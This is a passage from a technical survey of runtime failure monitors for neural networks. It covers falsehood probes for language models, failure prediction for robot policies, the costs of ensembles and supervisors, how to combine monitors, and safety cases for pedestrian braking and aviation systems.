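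Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so sampling was no less useful overall. But wrong answers agreed with each other more often, and one single-pass score reversed in the smaller model, where a high probability for the answer was a sign of a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on. An engineer who changes this setting should therefore test the monitor again, even though the network is the same.

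### A separate model as the checker

The last row of Tan and colleagues' table reports a monitor that also uses a second language model, which receives the question and the first model's answer. A second probe scores this model's hidden states, and the monitor combines the two probes' scores. This works because different models tend to repeat different falsehoods. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a repeated error. Unlike the members of a deep ensemble, these two models come from different developers.

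Even a small checker can help. For answers from Qwen2.5 7B, Tan and colleagues raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.825 to 0.845 by adding a Llama model with 3 billion weights, and to 0.879 by adding one with 70 billion. When Obeso and colleagues used one model's probe on another model's answers, the AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on its own answers, but every probe did worse on text from larger models. They suggest that a smaller model may lack the knowledge to recognise that an obscure statement is true.

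A separate checker can also monitor a model whose weights are secret. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses a second model's hidden states to find text that a source document does not support. That is a narrower task than finding falsehoods, because a summary can contain a true statement that is not in the document. The training and test examples followed the same annotation convention, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have partly learned it.

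### Robot policies on seen and unseen tasks

A vision-language-action policy controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction such as "put the carrot in the bowl". *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* compared monitors for these policies, including a new one that learns from recorded failures. OpenVLA, one of the policies, outputs its movements as tokens, so token probabilities are available. Another policy, π0, turns random noise into movements. The monitors based on repeated sampling drew ten actions at every step.

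Each monitor had to predict whether a simulated run would fail. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs accepted. Random guessing would score about 0.5. "Unseen" tasks were absent from the monitor's training data.

| Monitor | Type | OpenVLA, seen | OpenVLA, unseen | π0, seen | π0, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Outlier score | 0.670 | 0.513 | 0.788 | 0.634 |
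| Nearest neighbours | Outlier score | 0.758 | 0.639 | 0.580 | 0.623 |
| LogpZO | Outlier score | 0.658 | 0.545 | 0.786 | 0.681 |
| EigenScore | Repeated sampling | 0.663 | 0.671 | 0.691 | 0.613 |
| STAC | Repeated sampling | 0.665 | 0.624 | 0.619 | 0.490 |
| Average token entropy | Token uncertainty | 0.513 | 0.491 | not applicable | not applicable |
| SAFE-MLP | Trained on failures | 0.823 | 0.775 | 0.870 | 0.801 |
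| Hide-and-Seek | Trained on failures | 0.852 | 0.834 | 0.885 | 0.892 |

Outlier scores lost the most accuracy on new tasks. With OpenVLA, the average balanced accuracy of the study's five outlier scores fell from 0.63 on seen tasks to 0.54 on unseen ones, while the average for the four sampling methods stayed at 0.62. With π0, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.58 for the outlier scores and from 0.63 to 0.61 for the sampling methods.

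These results illustrate the difference between detecting unfamiliarity and predicting failure. A robot's activations are likely to be unusual during a new task whether it succeeds or fails, so an outlier score raises false alarms on successful runs. Mahalanobis distance might have been good at telling new tasks from old ones, but the test did not measure that.

The pattern did not hold for a third policy, π0.5, on a different set of tasks. The outlier scores averaged 0.61 on seen tasks and 0.63 on unseen ones, while the sampling methods fell from 0.60 to 0.57. Many of the individual figures also varied by 0.05 or more between the experiment's three repetitions.

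Token uncertainty predicted failure no better than chance. A robot policy can assign high probability to a movement that misses a cup, or split its probability between two paths that would both work, so uncertainty about the next movement doesn't reliably predict the outcome. The monitors trained on failures did best overall. Access to failures alone doesn't explain their lead, because the researchers had also extended the outlier scores to use failed runs.

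A separate vision-language model given the video reached 0.712 with OpenVLA, compared with 0.843 for Hide-and-Seek. A run counted as a failure if the checker flagged any single frame as one, which makes false alarms likely in long runs. On a physical robot arm, the researchers left out repeated sampling because it was too slow, so the study does not directly compare it with outlier scores there.

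### Measuring progress through a task

Recorded failures are expensive to collect, so Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a monitor on successful runs only. A linear probe estimates from π0.5's activations what fraction of the task remains. The anomaly score at step t is

estimated fraction remaining − (1 − t/μ)

where μ is the average length of a successful run. Suppose that μ is 100 steps. At step 60, 0.4 of the task should remain. If the probe's estimate is 0.7, the robot is behind schedule and the score is 0.3.

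They tested the monitor on 600 simulated runs, half of them failures. The table compares it with others by AUROC for whole runs.

| Monitor | Basis of the score | All tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND-OE | Unfamiliar camera images | 0.874 | 0.661 |
| LogpZO | Unfamiliar activations | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| ACE | Spread of sampled actions | 0.793 | 0.843 |
| STAC | Consistency of successive actions | 0.477 | 0.482 |
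| SAFE-MLP | Activations, trained on failures | 0.930 | 0.896 |
| Progress probe | Activations, trained on successes | 0.909 | 0.900 |

Again, the outlier scores worked well on known tasks but were much less useful on new ones, while the spread of sampled actions remained useful on both. STAC performed near chance in both cases, so the choice of sampling score matters here too.

At a 5% false alarm rate, the progress probe caught 64% of failures, but only 19% by the middle of the run. Its alarms came 60% of the way through on average. SAFE-LSTM, a version of SAFE with a memory of earlier steps, caught 72% of failures, and its alarms came 53% of the way through on average. An alarm after the halfway point may well come too late for a robot carrying something fragile.

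The progress probe's success may also come partly from measuring elapsed time. Once a run exceeds the average length, the probe's score keeps rising even if the activations stay the same, and a robot that never completes its task will often run longer than one that succeeds. The comparison did not include a simple timer, which would have shown how much the activations add. When the monitor classified individual moments instead of whole runs, its AUROC was 0.788.

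On known tasks with a physical robot arm, the progress probe's reported average AUROC for individual moments was 0.78, against 0.69 for LogpZO. However, the six task results in the same table average 0.72 for the probe and 0.76 for LogpZO, so the probe's lead is doubtful. Its lead on unseen tasks, 0.81 to 0.69, is consistent with the individual task results. The probe did worst on pouring coffee beans, with an AUROC of 0.26. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that beans can spill during an otherwise normal movement and occupy too little of the image to change the activations much. When they trained the probe without that task, its AUROC on the task was 0.84, but the difference is hard to interpret with only 20 runs per task.

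## What each monitor costs, and how to combine them

In many systems, supervisors take less computation than Monte Carlo dropout or deep ensembles, but an autoencoder can take more than a small ensemble. *What Did I Learn?* (Braat, Buermann and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual argument for supervisors, which is that Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles require modifications to the model and significantly increase computing time.

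In the table, T is the number of dropout passes and M the number of networks in an ensemble.

| Monitor | Extra training | Passes through the network | Extra memory and stored data | Changes to the network | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, energy | None | 1 | One threshold | None | Set a new threshold |
| ODIN | None, but two settings to tune | 2 forward, 1 backward | Activations for the backward pass | None | Tune again |
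| Mahalanobis distance | None | 1 | Class averages and one matrix | None | Recompute both |
| Nearest neighbours, distance-ratio surprise | None | 1, plus a search | One vector per training image | None | Recompute every vector |
| Autoencoder | One extra network | 1, plus one through the autoencoder | The autoencoder | None | Nothing, if the data are the same |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None if the network has dropout layers | T | Almost none | Dropout stays on | Set a new threshold |
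| Deep ensemble | M − 1 more networks | M | M − 1 more sets of weights | None | Retrain all M |

An ensemble doesn't change the network's architecture, so the objection about modifications applies mainly to dropout. Grewal and colleagues had to add dropout between the layers of their driving network and retrain it.

With 512 activations per image, a nearest-neighbour supervisor would need about 2 gigabytes for a million training images, while the Mahalanobis matrix stays at about 1 megabyte.

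Distance-ratio surprise also gets slower as the training set grows, because finding the two examples it needs takes about one distance calculation per training example. The engineer can do most of these calculations in advance, since they compare training examples with each other and don't depend on the new input. With ten equally common classes, that leaves about a tenth of the calculations for each prediction.

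### Time and memory in the driving study

Grewal and colleagues took these measurements on 11,031 images from two laps of normal driving, using only the main processor of a desktop computer with 32 GB of memory. They ran the networks of an ensemble in parallel, and did the same with the dropout passes.

| Monitor | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 2.5 ms | not reported |
| Ensemble of 50 | 17.7 ms | 1.37 GB |
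| Dropout, 32 passes | 13.6 ms | 0.64 GB |
| Dropout, 128 passes | 46.9 ms | not reported |
| SelfOracle's autoencoder | 12.8 ms | 27.6 GB |

The ensemble of five was about five times as fast as the autoencoder and predicted failures better overall. Dropout was slower than the small ensemble mainly because it made more predictions; each extra dropout pass added about 0.35 ms, and each extra network about 0.34 ms. At that rate, roughly 35 driving networks would take as long as the autoencoder.

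The 27.6 GB of memory reported for the autoencoder looks too high to be what the method needs. One driving network takes up 4.7 MB, so that much memory would hold almost 6,000 of them. The figure works out at 2.5 MB per test image, which suggests that the program kept all the images and their rebuilt copies in memory instead of handling them one at a time. A program that nearly fills a computer's memory may also run slowly, so a better implementation might take less than 12.8 ms.

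The time for ThirdEye, the attention-map monitor, raises a similar doubt. Grewal and colleagues report that it was 105 times slower than ensembles, or at least 260 ms per image. Its 20 noisy copies need about 40 forward and backward passes, which should take roughly 14 ms on this network. The measured times therefore depend on how each method was programmed as much as on the method itself.

### The ratio of monitor size to network size

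Let N be the time for one pass through the network and S the extra time for a supervisor. The network and supervisor together take N + S, and an ensemble of M networks takes MN. The supervisor is cheaper when

S / N < M − 1

Running a network with a supervisor takes less time than running an ensemble of five such networks if the supervisor takes less than four times as long as the network. Suppose the supervisor is an autoencoder that takes 12 ms. If the network takes 0.34 ms, the network and supervisor together take about 12.3 ms, while the ensemble takes 1.7 ms. If the network takes 50 ms, the totals are 62 ms with the supervisor and 250 ms for the ensemble. The two methods take the same time when the network takes 3 ms.

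The autoencoder needed more compute than extra copies of the driving network because that network was so small. For most large vision models, an autoencoder would need far less compute than four more copies of the model. Supervisors that reuse the outputs or activations of the ordinary pass add almost no compute, so they usually need less than an ensemble of any size, unless they have to search a very large training set.

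This rule counts total computation, not waiting time. With a separate processor for each network, an ensemble can produce a prediction as quickly as one network, but it still uses M times the hardware and energy. An autoencoder can also run in parallel with the network.

A monitor for video can also skip frames. An engineer could run one network on every frame to steer the car and the other four on every third frame. This would cut the extra computation by two-thirds and, at 30 frames a second, delay an alarm by less than a tenth of a second.

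### Cheaper ensembles

One way to make an ensemble cheaper is to share layers. All the members use the same early layers, and each has its own final layers. If the shared layers do a share a of the computation, M members cost

a + M(1 − a)

ordinary passes. With a at 0.9, five members cost 1.4 passes instead of 5. The same saving is available for dropout if the network has dropout only near its output. The program runs the earlier layers once and repeats the rest, so with a at 0.99, 32 predictions cost about 1.3 passes.

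However, sharing layers limits how much the members can differ. If the shared layers discard the difference between dogs and cats, no member can recover it. The last-layer ensemble in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, whose members shared all other layers, did worse than nearest neighbours on the same features.

Distillation removes the repeated predictions. The engineer trains an ensemble, trains a single "student" network to reproduce the ensemble's average output, and deploys only the student. Training takes more computation than before, but each prediction takes one pass.

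The ensemble's average prediction doesn't show how much its members disagreed. An engineer can train the student network to report that spread as well, but the student learns it only on the images used for distillation. On an unfamiliar image, its estimate of the disagreement may be as unreliable as any other prediction.

### Joining two monitors with "or"

The simplest combination rejects an input if either monitor rejects it. Suppose monitor A misses 20% of bad inputs and monitor B misses 30%. If the misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of bad inputs get past both monitors, so the combination catches 94%.

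In practice, some inputs are hard for both. With m_A and m_B for the two miss rates and r for the correlation between the misses, the share that both miss is

m_A m_B + r√[m_A(1 − m_A) m_B(1 − m_B)]

| Relation between the misses | Missed by both | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (r = 0) | 6% | 94% |
| Correlated (r = 0.5) | 15% | 85% |
| B misses everything that A misses | 20% | 80% |

In the last row, B adds no detections to A's, but it may still add false alarms. If each monitor has a false alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate is 9.75% when the false alarms are independent, and between 5% and 10% otherwise.

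To keep the total false alarm rate at 5%, the engineer has to set each monitor's threshold for about 2.5%, which makes both monitors miss more unfamiliar inputs. A fair test therefore compares the combination with the better single monitor at the same total false alarm rate.

Monitors with opposite weaknesses make the best pairs. In Weiss and colleagues' test, softmax confidence was excellent on ambiguous images, and Mahalanobis surprise was much better on invalid ones. Running both takes little more computation than one forward pass.

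Grewal and colleagues did not test any combinations. They expected dropout with SelfOracle to score no higher than an ensemble because it needs more computation, but the extra computation does not indicate how many failures a combination would catch.

### A cheap monitor that calls an expensive one

Another combination uses a cheap monitor to decide which inputs need a closer look. Suppose that softmax confidence sends the most doubtful 10% of inputs to an ensemble of five, which includes the ordinary network. The other four networks run on only a tenth of the inputs, so the average cost is

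1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 passes

The system rejects an input only if both softmax confidence and the ensemble flag it. If softmax confidence flags 90% of the bad inputs for the ensemble to check, and the ensemble rejects 90% of those, the system catches 81% of the bad inputs. If softmax confidence also flags 10% of the good inputs, and the ensemble rejects 20% of those, the false alarm rate is 2%.

The ensemble cannot correct the first monitor's misses because it only receives the inputs that monitor flags. The first threshold therefore has to be set to flag inputs readily, and the method fails on inputs that make the network confidently wrong. For example, Henriksson and colleagues' VGG16 network usually gave random noise a higher softmax confidence than real photographs, so most of the noise would never have reached the ensemble.

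The saving in computation is also an average. When a car drives into fog, the first monitor may flag every frame, and all five networks then have to run on each one. An engineer who must guarantee a response time needs enough hardware for that case, so this arrangement saves energy but may not reduce the amount of hardware needed.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues combined three monitors on their experimental runway detector, one for each target in their scheme:

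1. **Approach rule.** Before detection, a rule checks the aircraft's position and angles against the permitted approach. In operation, this information would come from sensors such as GPS.
2. **Image checks.** The system then checks whether the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges are within the usual ranges.
3. **Box monitor.** After detection, a version of Outside-the-Box compares values from the layer before the detector's output with those from correct detections in training.

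The researchers trained the detector on 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. They counted the detector as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or drew a box that did not match it closely enough. Three metrics describe the result, each as a share of all the test images:

- **Safety gain:** the detector is wrong and the monitor rejects the image.
- **Residual hazard:** the detector is wrong and the monitor accepts the image.
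- **Availability cost:** the detector is right and the monitor rejects the image.

The last column of the table, calculated from the others, gives the share of accepted images on which the detector was wrong.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Approach rule | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
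| Image checks | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Box monitor | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| Approach rule and image checks | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| Approach rule and box monitor | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| Image checks and box monitor | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined safety gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains. The measured combined gain was 0.097, close to the 0.102 expected if the monitors missed errors independently, so they mostly caught different errors.

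But monitors that rejected images at random would also miss errors independently of one another, and two of these three were not much better than random. The image checks rejected 20% of the detector's errors and 19% of its correct answers, and the approach rule rejected 23% of errors and 20% of correct answers. Only the box monitor rejected errors clearly more often than correct answers, 20% versus 8%.

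Together, the approach rule, the box monitor and the image checks rejected about 41% of the images, but the error rate on the rest fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Without the image checks, the other two did just as well and accepted many more images. In the full series, the image checks added 0.028 to the safety gain and 0.116 to the availability cost, while the box monitor added 0.023 to the safety gain and 0.036 to the availability cost.

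These metrics undervalue the approach rule, which is meant to reject images outside the operating conditions even if the detector would have got them right. They also somewhat undervalue the image checks, which are meant for unusual images. Dario and colleagues therefore repeated the test with five kinds of corruption at three strengths, leaving out the approach rule because the corruption did not change the aircraft's position. Three of the 15 results show the range.

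| Corruption | Detector wrong | Image checks: safety gain | Image checks: availability cost | Box monitor: safety gain | Box monitor: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, weak | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.679 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Fog, weak | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.311 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |

The image checks caught every error on noisy images, but only by rejecting almost all of those images, including ones the detector could handle. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such images should be rare. On images with frosted blur, both the image checks and the box monitor missed most of the errors. The researchers conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for a safety-critical system.

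### Is a supervisor independent enough for a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, with documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. Hodge and colleagues add that it must show the system will remain safe in operation, which is one reason to include a monitor.

Multiplying a network's error rate by its monitor's miss rate gives the rate of undetected errors only if the miss rate was measured on that network's own errors. Suppose a network is wrong on 1 input in 1,000, which is 100 errors in 100,000 inputs. If its monitor misses 1% of those errors, only 1 should get through. But if the 1% came from a test on obviously foreign images, and the monitor misses 30% of the network's real errors, 30 get through.

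*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and runs in a simulator. When radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks that part of the image, and a set of rules looks for impossibilities such as a flying pedestrian. SMIRK then brakes if its confidence in the detection is high enough.

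When the autoencoder rejects an image, SMIRK doesn't brake. Borg and colleagues reasoned that the driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses, but can't prevent a sudden stop for a traffic cone. They added the autoencoder to reduce these false stops.

The network and the autoencoder learned from the same images, which contained only three human figures: a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business casual. Engineers who had not helped develop the network then tested it on a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, and on cubes and pyramids. The table counts the results within 80 metres of the car.

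| System | Correct detections | False detections | Missed pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 151,976 | 330 | 210 |
| Network and autoencoder | 149,214 | 23 | 2,972 |

The autoencoder rejected every cube and pyramid that the network had mistaken for a person, which brought SMIRK's false detections within its limit. SMIRK then met all its requirements, but it missed 14 times as many pedestrians as it did without the autoencoder.

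Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were images of the construction worker, and all were within 50 metres of the car. The worker was unfamiliar, since the training images contained nobody dressed like him, but the network alone had missed him in only 54 images.

SMIRK also keeps treating an object as an anomaly once the autoencoder has rejected it, so one bad frame could prevent braking altogether. However, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 simulated drives with pedestrians, although it still hit two who started too close to the car.

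The two components failed on different inputs, despite learning from the same data. Because the system brakes only when both agree, this difference made it miss more people. Their shared training data also included few images of pedestrians close up, and the autoencoder was so unreliable on such images that Borg and colleagues switched it off within 10 metres.

In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) argue that a monitor and a fallback are not a general substitute for safety guarantees on the network. Detecting unsafe conditions may take a system as complex as the network, and switching to the fallback can introduce new faults. Even a perfect monitor would only detect the network's failures, without making them less frequent.

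Their analysis of a system that warns pilots about other aircraft also shows why a monitor is worth having. They class a failure as minor if the system reports it to the crew, but as hazardous if the system fails silently when another aircraft poses a threat. They therefore treat the detector of unfamiliar inputs as essential, and want the network, its tracking software and this detector to meet a high level of assurance together. The developer should also estimate how often the detector will miss unfamiliar inputs.

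The report is not binding, and EASA is still writing its rules. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes a first proposal, open to comment for three months, and a second planned for 2026.

A supervisor trained on the network's own data is useful extra evidence in a safety case today, but it is too closely related to the network to be the only safeguard. An ensemble trained on that data has the same weakness.

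Cima and colleagues describe a more independent arrangement for an aircraft that uses a network to follow the centreline while taxiing. The monitor can stop the aircraft if GPS and inertial sensors show that it has strayed too far, or if a conventional vision algorithm's estimate of the line's position differs from the network's. A variational autoencoder can also trigger a stop, but its designers call it "not a trusted component" and don't rely on it to enforce safety.
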